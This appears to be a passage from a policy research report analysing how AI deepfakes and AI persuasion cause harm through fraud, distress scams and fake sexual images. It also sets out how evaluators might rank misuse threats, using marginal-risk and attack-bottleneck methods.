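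Vividness may explain some of the harm, judging by an experiment that PsyPost describes, in which participants saw invented political stories. In the first of two studies, 6% of participants falsely remembered an event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better deepfake made with a paid service. But the effect on political attitudes was modest, and absent for one of the two stories.

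Few other studies make the comparison. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, found 22 experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Only six compared deepfakes with other formats, with mixed results. The topic may also matter. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, found that text, AI-generated and video-based falsehoods about the missing flight MH370 were equally credible, but the pattern differed for falsehoods about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

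The evidence that deepfakes stir emotions is better. *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and found that deepfakes heightened emotional responses. According to UTSA, where Kang works, the responses were stronger than those to traditional video or text, even though deepfakes did not always deceive people.

A more shocking fake isn't necessarily more effective, because shock can also make people suspicious. In a second experiment by Barari and colleagues, respondents tried to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight videos. 21% recognised a fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about tax, while 89% recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Christopher Lucas concludes that fakes of more controversial events are less credible. He may be right, but these two clips are weak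 evidence for it, because anyone who followed the news knew that Trump had not resigned and could identify the fake from that alone.

### What makes a conversation persuasive?

Most recent experiments on AI persuasion use text conversations, which have no faces or voices. In the largest project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with an AI system and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved opinions by 6 to 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by 9 to 10.5.

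Both versions used text, so the extra 3 points or so came from interaction. That gain may not be much larger than the gain from video. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, video's advantage in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues would also be about 3 points. But a scammer who writes to someone every day gets the benefit of interaction without making a video.

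In a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts worked better than more emotional approaches. Telling the AI to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. It was less persuasive than with that basic instruction when it tried to appeal to people's moral values or used "deep canvassing", a technique based on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

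*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

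When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims persuaded more, and accuracy seemed to matter little. This is fairly strong evidence that AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, although the limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation, which could also have affected the results.

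Fraud depends on getting people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with AI. In their second experiment, with 9,950 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The ways of talking that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

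That experiment compared eight strategies, including one that used vivid imagery and moral outrage. Presenting facts about the issue produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points), and a strategy that could combine all the others produced the largest (23.7 points). The emotional strategy produced an increase of somewhere between 16 and 21 points. It therefore helped, but so did every other strategy, and the differences were small. People risk almost nothing by signing a petition, so the strategies could rank differently when someone is deciding whether to send their savings.

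AI can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. In the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, so the result doesn't show how well an emotional appeal would have worked.

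Other evidence also suggests that facts work better than emotion for changing political opinions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews an experiment in which AI tried to win support for a presidential candidate in the 2024 US election. Facts were among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. However, the AI chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals mostly in conversations that were already going badly.

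None of these experiments tested whether the AI would have been more persuasive with a voice or a face. *Future You* (2025) came closer by having people talk to an AI version of their future selves through text, a voice or an animated avatar. Persuasion and trust did not differ significantly between the three formats. But each group had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

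One AI researcher surveyed for *The Verification Crisis* (2026) thought personalised text conversations threatened democracy more than a fake video, which people can debunk. The experiments support the concern about conversation more than the concern about personalisation, which added less than half a point on average in the *Science* study. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas outside an experiment someone first has to get people to reply.

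### Three emotional routes to harm

The experiments mostly measure whether a message changes someone's mind. Fakes can also do harm through emotion by rushing people, keeping them attached to a scammer, or humiliating someone who never received a message.

| | Panic | Affection or greed | Shame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical case | Fake call from a relative in trouble | Romance or investment scam | Fake sexual image |
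| Time needed | Minutes | Weeks or months | None, though the harm can last for years |
| Usual media | Voice | Text, sometimes with video or calls | Images or video |
| Who feels the emotion | The person who pays | The person who pays | The person in the image |
| Does someone have to believe it? | Yes, briefly | Yes, for a long time | No |

In virtual kidnapping, a type of distress scam, a caller claims to be holding a relative who is in fact safe. A parent might hear a few seconds of crying before the caller takes over and tells them not to hang up. The cloned voice can be brief, so the parent has little time to notice flaws. The scam then relies mostly on fear, which discourages the parent from ringing the child.

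The same urgency probably limits how much the scammer can take. A frightened parent can send only the money they can get quickly, and the scam is likely to fail as soon as they reach the child.

Victims of romance and investment scams have plenty of time to check, so scammers have to make them reluctant to. Someone who has fallen in love, or has watched fake profits rise for a month, has a reason not to check. These scams also resemble a strategy in the petition experiment that led people through a series of growing commitments and raised signing by 20.6 points. Mark, the victim of the Tbilisi call centre, similarly started with a small deposit.

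Long contact also matters because the effect of persuasion can fade. In the follow-up to the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. A scammer who chats with a victim every day can keep renewing the effect.

### Fake sexual images

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the clearest case of harm through shame. Ching and colleagues note that fake pornography can damage someone's reputation even after people have identified it as fake, because it shows the person in a realistic and humiliating position. Proving the picture is fake may help the victim, but classmates or colleagues will still have seen it.

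An experiment using misleading videos of a politician gives some indirect support for this. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) showed 802 people either a deepfake, a crudely edited video or a real video with a false context, all carrying the same false message. People found the deepfake hard to believe, but it still worsened their view of the politician. The experiment did not involve sexual material, and some people may have been fooled even though the average credibility rating was low.

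In August 2024, many cases came to light in South Korean schools. According to Raza, they involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and more than 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The images spread mainly through group chats on encrypted messaging services.

The 80% may not represent everyone who made such images, since teenagers who target their classmates are probably easier to identify than strangers. But the cases show that a fake can do widespread harm without reaching a large public audience. Many of the people in those chats probably knew or suspected that the images were fake. Cheap tools and private group chats also helped make the abuse possible, so emotion alone can't explain why it spread.

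This harm doesn't depend on deception, so labels and detection software are only limited help in preventing it. Detection can help a platform find and remove images, but the person shown is still humiliated when an image is labeled "AI-generated". Lawmakers have instead tried to get the images removed or restrict the tools. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

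The European Union has gone further by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 and also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban could prevent some images from being made, while a removal law applies only after someone has shared them. It is too early to know how well the ban works, and enforcement may be difficult. Meta ran thousands of ads for such apps in 2026, and people can also run image models on their own computers.

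### Does stronger emotion mean greater harm?

The claim that emotion explains harm is hard to test because nearly every scam arouses some emotion. One can credit fear when distress calls succeed and greed when investment scams do. A fair test would need a measure of emotional strength that doesn't depend on the outcome. Researchers could ask people to rate the emotional strength of real scam messages and recordings without telling them how much the victims lost, then compare the ratings with the losses.

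The FBI's figures are strong evidence against a simpler version of the claim, that the most intense emotions cause the largest losses. Few scams are more frightening than a call from a child who seems to be in danger, but reported losses to distress scams in 2025 were just over $5 million, compared with $632 million for AI-related investment fraud.

Underreporting is unlikely to reverse that order. For actual losses to be equal, victims would have to report investment fraud at about 125 times the rate they report distress scams. Even if they reported investment fraud at the rate Gallup found for large losses (20%) and distress scams at the rate for very small losses (3%), investment fraud losses would still be about 19 times as large as distress scam losses.

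The same adjustment could reverse smaller differences. AI-related romance fraud cost victims a reported $19 million, nearly four times as much as distress scams. If the reporting rate were 20% for romance fraud and 3% for distress scams, actual losses would be about $95 million and $170 million respectively. These rates are deliberately extreme, but they show that it is uncertain which type of fraud caused larger losses.

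Better reporting of financial losses would still leave out much of the harm that emotion does. A parent who believes for ten minutes that their child has been kidnapped, then reaches the child and pays nothing, has no financial loss to report.

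## Which features predict harm best when taken together?

In a comparison of twelve well-known cases, the delivery channel separates harmful fakes from harmless ones better than production cost, verification difficulty or emotional payload does. The channel doesn't account for the harm from fake sexual images, which can do harm through any channel. The comparison is weak evidence because the sample is small and the cases were chosen and coded after their outcomes were known.

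### The Zelenskyy video

On March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into a news broadcast on Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), they changed the scrolling text to a fake message from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. The text also claimed that he had fled Kyiv.

The same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a deepfake video with a similar message and reported that hackers had posted it on Ukrainian websites. The fake president stood behind a podium and said he had "decided to return Donbas", a region in eastern Ukraine, according to Cluley's *Deepfake President Zelensky calls on Ukraine to surrender, as TV station hacked* (2022). People also spread the message on VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook.

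Zelenskyy quickly filmed a short reply in which he called the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the fake's poor picture and sound, and Meta removed it from its platforms. The fake had no known effect on the fighting, though some Russian commenters guessed that Zelenskyy had posted it himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab quoted by Fortune (2022), gave two reasons why the Zelenskyy deepfake failed: it was unconvincing, and Zelenskyy could reply fast. The hacked broadcast lets us roughly separate the two, because it also carried running text that summarised the video, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). The text had none of the video's visual flaws, such as the badly attached head, but it failed too. A fast reply might therefore also have defeated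 a better video, although a flawless video would probably have been more persuasive than a line of text.

### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the encrypted messaging app Signal under a name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two of them got voicemails, and one got a text inviting them to talk on Signal. The State Department thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice messages to get information or access to accounts.

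One US official said an AI impostor's attempts to pose as Marco Rubio were unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). The official is probably right, but a foreign minister who had revealed something to the impostor would have little reason to announce it.

The attempts resembled a longer campaign of impersonation, which the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces back to at least 2023. The impostor usually sends a text message first and almost immediately asks to move to an encrypted app. Once there, the impostor chats about a subject the target knows well or offers a meeting with the president. The impostor may then ask for a wire transfer, a copy of a passport, or a code that gives the impostor the target's contact list.

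A stolen contact list can supply the next targets. In an earlier case Lee describes, someone posing as Susie Wiles, Donald Trump's chief of staff, seemed to have obtained the contacts in Wiles's phone. The FBI doesn't say in its warning how many victims there were, but the campaign has lasted for years, so it presumably either works sometimes or costs very little.

### Twelve cases compared

The table below compares these two failures with ten other cases. Each feature has two possible values, based on what someone could have known before the fake reached its target.

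- Production is cheap if one person could make the fake in about a day with software that was easy to get at the time.
- The channel is closed if the fake goes to one person or a small group, and open if thousands of people get the same thing.
- Checking is easy if someone the target trusts could settle the matter before the target has to act.
- Emotion is strong if the content would frighten, shame, anger or tempt most people in the same position.

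| Case | Production | Channel | Checking | Emotion | Harm on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex video of Rana Ayyub, 2018 | Costly | Open | Hard | Strong | One person, severely |
| Call to energy firm, 2019 | Cheap | Closed | Easy | Weak | €220,000 |
| Zelenskyy video, 2022 | Cheap | Open | Easy | Strong | None known |
| Tbilisi call centre, from 2022 | Cheap | Closed | Hard | Strong | About $35 million; at least 6,179 people |
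| Pentagon explosion image, 2023 | Cheap | Open | Easy | Strong | Brief fall in share prices |
| Slovak election recording, 2023 | Cheap | Open | Hard | Strong | None shown |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Cheap | Open | Easy | Weak | None measured |
| Arup video meeting, 2024 | Costly | Closed | Easy | Weak | About $26 million |
| Call to Ferrari, 2024 | Cheap | Closed | Easy | Weak | None |
| South Korean schools, 2024 | Cheap | Closed | Easy | Strong | Thousands of people |
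| Rubio messages, 2025 | Cheap | Closed | Easy | Weak | None known |
| Connolly withdrawal video, 2025 | Cheap | Open | Easy | Weak | None shown |

Five of these cases did clear and lasting harm: Ayyub, the energy firm, Tbilisi, Arup and the South Korean schools. The next table shows how well some simple rules would have identified them.

| Rule | Correct out of 12 | Cases it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
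| No fake does harm | 7 | All five harmful cases |
| Cheap fakes do harm | 3 | Ayyub, Arup and all seven harmless cases |
| Strongly emotional fakes do harm | 7 | Energy firm, Arup, Zelenskyy, Pentagon, Slovakia |
| Fakes that are hard to check do harm | 8 | Energy firm, Arup, South Korea, Slovakia |
| Fakes in closed channels do harm | 9 | Ayyub, Ferrari, Rubio |
| Fakes do harm if the channel is closed or they are sexual images of a real person | 10 | Ferrari, Rubio |

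Predicting no harm every time would be right in seven of the twelve cases, so a useful feature has to do better. Predicting harm only when the channel is closed does only slightly better. Even if the channel made no difference, at least four of the five harmful cases would fall among the six closed ones about one time in eight.

Two of the codes are also debatable. The Tbilisi scheme began with open advertisements, and some of the South Korean chat groups may have been large. If both cases counted as open, the channel's score would drop to seven. The combined rule scores ten, but that score benefits from hindsight, because the part about sexual images was added only to correct the mistake about Ayyub.

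Production cost predicts harm poorly because the table includes only fakes that someone made. A high cost can stop people from making a fake at all, and the table omits those cases. Both costly fakes did serious harm, perhaps because people go to that much trouble only when they badly want the result.

Verification difficulty fails to predict harm mostly in cases where the target could have checked but didn't, as at the energy firm and Arup. The Arup and Ferrari cases are coded almost identically and differed mainly in what the employee did, which no outsider could have known beforehand. A better feature would be whether the company required employees to call back before making large payments, but companies seldom publish such rules.

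### Other measures of harm

Closed channels seem to be the best predictor of financial loss, since all three cases with recorded losses used them. The Tbilisi scheme and the South Korean schools case harmed by far the most people. They are also the only cases in the table that combined cheap production, a closed channel and strong emotion.

The result is different for public outcomes. The only fake with a visible effect on them was the Pentagon image, which was open and easy to check. Traders can sell within minutes, so prices fell before a correction could reach everyone. This is like the "chokepoint" Chesney and Citron expected in elections, and it suggests that an open fake can matter if people act on it immediately.

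### Existing criminal businesses

AI might do the most harm where criminals already have victims to approach and ways to collect money. If so, closed channels may seem to predict harm only because established fraudsters use them.

A case that US prosecutors announced in November 2026 shows that much of an AI fraud can consist of old techniques. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, describes charges that three men targeted thousands of victims between July 2024 and February 2026. Typically, an employee in a company's accounting department would get an email, apparently from the chief executive, about a "confidential financial transaction". The employee would sign a non-disclosure agreement and then contact a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who was also an impostor.

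The men allegedly used AI to imitate the voices and images of executives and lawyers. But one also posed as lawyers, reading from a handwritten script, and another allegedly boasted that he had been laundering money since 1994. The payments went to accounts in at least nine countries. The charges are unproven, and lawyers for the third man say he had no involvement.

The seven losses Kapko lists total about $35 million, an average of $5 million each. If the other victims lost similar amounts, only about 26 organisations paid. The true number could be higher, since the listed losses may be among the largest, but most attempts probably failed. The case table hardly shows this because failed attempts in closed channels rarely become news.

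Other fraudsters have added AI to an existing scheme. The FBI warns that scammers who pose as its staff and approach people who have already lost money now also use AI-generated videos.

This explanation fits the financial losses in the table about as well as the closed channel does. The thieves who robbed the energy firm and Arup had bank accounts ready, and the Tbilisi operation was an established business. It doesn't fit the South Korean school cases, where most of the identified suspects were minors targeting people they knew. It is also better at predicting where criminals will adopt AI than whether a particular attempt will work, since the caller who failed to fool Ferrari presumably had a bank account ready too.

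### Cheap alternatives to AI

AI should add little harm where people can already do the same thing easily without it. That fits the 2024 elections, in which cheapfakes far outnumbered AI-made fakes. It also fits the South Korean schools, where teenagers had no easy way to make realistic sexual images of classmates before AI image tools became available.

Raza makes the point about schools in reply to a possible objection that these harms are mainly problems of social engineering and platform policy. Raza also argues that voice-clone scams were less common before consumer voice tools. That must be true, but people impersonated relatives on the phone long before AI, and there is little data on how much cloning has increased the total harm.

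This explanation fits fraud less well, because criminals adopted AI even though they already had email, actors and cheap labour. The interviews in *Generative Propaganda* suggest one reason. In India, where labour was cheap, operators still paid people to post political messages. But people were a poor substitute for AI at varying the wording, so operators used AI for that step to keep fact-checkers from noticing a coordinated campaign.

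Even where AI adds little, as it may in romance scams, the total harm can still be large.

### Legal and reputational cost

*Generative Propaganda* offers another explanation for why deceptive political deepfakes were rarer than expected. Its researchers interviewed 72 people. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke to fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against online manipulation. In India that June, they also interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make such content.

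The researchers argue that fear of the law and of losing a good reputation held people back more than cost, quality or distribution did. Skilled users could run open-source models themselves, and campaigns could pay influencers and content farms to spread the results. One consultant made an AI image look like a cartoon so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The founder of a marketing firm said that nobody in his small industry would hire him again if he did something shady.

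Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs after the company began charging about $1 a month. A dollar would deter few people, but paying it linked them to an identifiable account. This evidence is suggestive at best, because some users may have switched to free tools.

The theory explains why scams and sexual deepfakes spread anyway. Scammers are already breaking the law, so a deepfake adds little legal risk. Many apps for making fake nudes operate where the law is unclear or unenforced.

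The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers interviewed creators of political content only in India, and those with the most to hide may have refused to talk. Those who did talk had good reasons to say they obey the law. Legal fears also can't explain why the Zelenskyy video failed, since someone made it anyway. The researchers accept that foreign and anonymous groups are harder to deter, and add that a fake also has to fit what its audience already finds plausible.

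The 2026 US midterms are harder for the theory to explain. Campaigns have names and reputations to protect, yet they ran AI ads on a huge scale. Many of these ads probably deceived nobody, but the fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas is close to what the theory predicts campaigns would avoid. American campaigns may have faced weaker legal and reputational penalties than Indian influencers did, or the penalties may have shrunk as the practice became common.

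### How the explanations fit together

These explanations are partly compatible because they affect different terms in the profit formula. Production cost, legal risk and an existing criminal business mostly affect the number of attempts (N). The channel and the target's chance to check affect the share of attempts that succeed (q). The average take (L) depends on how much money the target controls and, in long scams, on how long affection or greed keeps the target paying.

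The formula doesn't apply to most sexual images, whose makers often want no money. Twelve cases are also far too few to estimate how much each factor contributes.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

Computer hacking provides a test case outside synthetic media. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software designed for security testing, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

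The agency said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This supports the idea that AI first helps people attempt more of the crimes they already know how to commit. It also counts against the view that AI adds little where other methods exist, since attacks rose even though human hackers could already exploit these weaknesses. It doesn't test whether closed channels matter, because exploiting a software weakness doesn't require persuading anyone.

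The pattern may not last. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week later. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The November finding describes what attackers were doing that autumn, and attackers with stronger models may do more. The case table could also become outdated if live video impersonation becomes cheap and reliable, since most of its cases predate that.

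### A prediction that could fail

The best-supported rule is that AI fakes cause the largest financial losses when scammers can deal with victims privately and the victims don't check independently before paying. If that is right, at least eight of the ten largest losses to AI fakes that become public in 2027 and 2028 should involve private contact with the victim before payment.

This prediction would be wrong if three or more of the top ten losses came from an open post, broadcast or advertisement alone. Examples would be a fake announcement that made investors sell their shares, or a celebrity video that sent viewers straight to a payment page.

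This is a fairly safe prediction, because many large frauds without AI also involve private contact. The part of the rule about checking can be tested more strictly. Companies that require a call to a known number before any large payment should lose much less to impersonation than similar companies that don't, even as fake voices and video improve. Insurers could test this if they recorded each client's payment rules with its claims. If both groups lost about the same amount, the rule would be wrong about checking.

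## How should evaluators rank misuse threats?

Evaluators should give priority to the threats where a test could prevent the most harm. How much a test could prevent depends on how much harm the threat does, how much a new model would add to that harm, and whether anyone would act on the result. An evaluation tests what an AI system can or will do, and developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release the system and what safeguards it needs. A thorough evaluation can take weeks of skilled work, so nobody can test every threat before every release.

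Evaluators should rank threat models. A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, by what steps, against whom and with what result. The medium alone is a poor basis for ranking because "fake video" includes a celebrity advertisement, a staged meeting with a chief financial officer and a sexual video of a classmate, which differ in who makes them, whom they harm and how to defend against them.

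### From attacker to test

A ranking procedure could have six steps:

1. Name the attacker and the victim. "A gang with 300 workers that looks for lonely people with savings" is specific enough to test, but "scammers" isn't.
2. Trace every step from first contact to harm, including the steps that don't use AI.
3. Find the step that costs the attacker the most money, skill or time.
4. Measure marginal uplift at that step, using the attacker's best alternative to the model as the baseline.
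5. Run the test in the delivery channel that the attacker would use.
6. Decide in advance which signs, such as a fall in price, would trigger a new ranking.

The table applies these steps to two kinds of fraud. The costliest steps are informed guesses.

| | Investment scam by text message | Call in an executive's cloned voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker and victim | A large gang; a person with savings | A small group with bank accounts ready; an employee who can make payments |
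| Steps | Find people, chat for weeks, show fake profits, take deposits, launder the money | Collect voice samples, choose an employee, invent a reason to pay, call, launder the money |
| Costliest step | The weeks of chat | Learning enough about the firm to make a believable request |
| Best alternative to the model | Low-paid or trafficked workers with scripts | A human impersonator, or email alone |
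| Channel for the test | A messaging app, for several weeks | An unexpected phone call during working hours |
| Sign to rank again | AI conversations become cheaper than workers | Thieves learn to intercept calls back to the real executive |

### Marginal risk

Measuring uplift is probably the hardest step, and researchers often skip it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for measuring it in open, downloadable models. They define marginal risk as the risk these models add beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search.

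The framework has six parts. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that already exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this six-part framework to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six parts. A study of targeted phishing, for example, did not examine whether AI-written emails would get past email filters. A study of disinformation estimated how much AI cut the cost of writing it but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably much larger. These gaps don't make the other six studies wrong, but they mean that none of them could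 show on its own that open models had made the threat worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also made their own preliminary assessments of the marginal risk from open models for two kinds of misuse. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone with no expertise could now use a model that another person had adapted to depict a particular victim. They judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that they had used open models successfully.

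The result depends on what evaluators compare the model with. If five successive models each let a gang earn 15% more than the previous one did, each model adds little, but together they double the gang's takings. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A fixed baseline is better for noticing a gradual rise in danger, while a current one is better for deciding whether holding back a particular model would help.

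### Finding the costliest step

Google DeepMind has a method for finding the steps where AI would help an attacker most, though it covers hacking rather than fraud. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is AI making stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise far cheaper. They suggest that evaluators could track the price of a basket of typical attacks, as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

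The method has four stages. Rodriguez and colleagues first chose seven types of attack, including phishing, partly by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, meaning phases that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Next they selected tests of the skills needed at those bottlenecks. The last stage is to run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much a model could reduce the resources an attacker needs.

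To check their choice of bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the days of work and direct expenses needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks without AI.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious software | 35.9% | 9 |
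| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the software from outside | 6.4% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 17.6% | 5 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages across all 13 attacks. On these figures, a model that made delivery free would cut the cost of an average attack by 8%, while one that made weaponization free would cut it by 36%. The figures are rough because only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack.

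Nobody seems to have published a similar survey for fraud, but staffing gives some idea of the costs. In the Myanmar scam operation that Gressel and colleagues described, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust. If all staff cost about the same, AI that did half of that work would cut the gang's labour costs by about 44%. Better face-swapping for an occasional video call would save much less, so evaluators have a good reason to test conversation before video for this type of scam.

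Cost can be misleading, however, because an attack can fail at a cheap step. If a thief is impersonating an executive, an employee who calls the real executive to check ends the fraud, even though the call costs the thief nothing. Evaluators should therefore also ask which step fails most often.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. It solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and similar tasks, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting flaws. The researchers point out that evaluations had mostly focused on exploiting flaws, so they may have missed the areas where AI would help attackers first. However, these success rates don't show how much money an attacker would save.

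### Testing in the real channel

A test can easily miss uplift by measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a scammer can hold 100 conversations a month without AI and 400 with it, and 1% of the people pay in either case. A test of how persuasive the conversations are would show no difference, even though the number of victims had risen from one to four a month. Rodriguez and colleagues call this kind of gain "throughput uplift". Evaluators could detect it by giving people playing the scammer a fixed number of hours and counting their successes.

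Evaluators could also test voice fraud more realistically than the usual listening experiment does. With the agreement of a firm and its staff, they could send employees unannounced requests for a payment in a dummy system. They would randomly assign each employee to receive the request in a call from a cloned voice, a call from a human impersonator or an email, and record how many paid before checking. The difference in payment rates between the clone and the impersonator would measure the uplift from cloning. If some employees also had to call back before paying, the test would show whether that rule mattered more than the quality of the voice.

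Defences need equally realistic tests. Evaluators should test voice-clone detectors on live calls over ordinary phone lines. Raza adds that a detector should check whether the voice belongs to the person it sounds like, as well as whether it is synthetic.

Testing a scam conversation would take weeks, and no ethical test can take people's savings. Evaluators could instead give volunteers some money to keep and see how much of it the AI persuades them to invest. People are probably less careful with money they have just been given, so evaluators need to compare the AI with a human scammer in the same test.

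Such tests are too slow to repeat for every model. A reasonable compromise is to run quick tests on each release and a long one whenever the quick results change noticeably. OpenAI already combines automated tests with occasional expert "deep dives" for the risks it tracks, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### When to rank again

A yearly review can be too slow, as the sudden growth in AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 showed.

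Judgements about hacking also became outdated quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues, who were assessing open models, judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them with little human direction. Astra is a closed model, so it doesn't directly contradict Kapoor and colleagues' assessment. But they had explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and anyone relying on their assessment could have watched for that change.

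Useful triggers include the following:

- AI becomes cheaper than the attacker's current method. For scam conversations, the relevant price is the cost of a trafficked worker, not last year's price for AI.
- A good enough model runs on an ordinary computer. In early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, the processors needed to run the open model Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, while small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. A developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines.
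- Someone releases an app that lets people without technical skills use a model for the attack.
- A common defence stops working.
- A new kind of attack appears, even if it fails, since a failed attempt shows that someone wants to do it.

Evaluators should write down specific thresholds beforehand. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss each warning sign as too small to matter.

### What developers test now

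Leading developers publish detailed criteria for hacking and biological weapons, but much less about fraud. OpenAI's documents are a useful guide to current practice because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the company first for risk assessment, partly for its broader set of evaluations.

OpenAI once tracked persuasion as a risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it as one of four categories, along with hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The company's safety report on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could speak, included a test of persuasion by medium with more than 3,800 Americans. AI-made audio clips shifted their political opinions about 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and spoken conversations with the AI shifted them about 65% as much as conversations with a person. The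 test used real speech and had a human baseline, but it measured political opinions rather than willingness to send money.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI" (*OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025).

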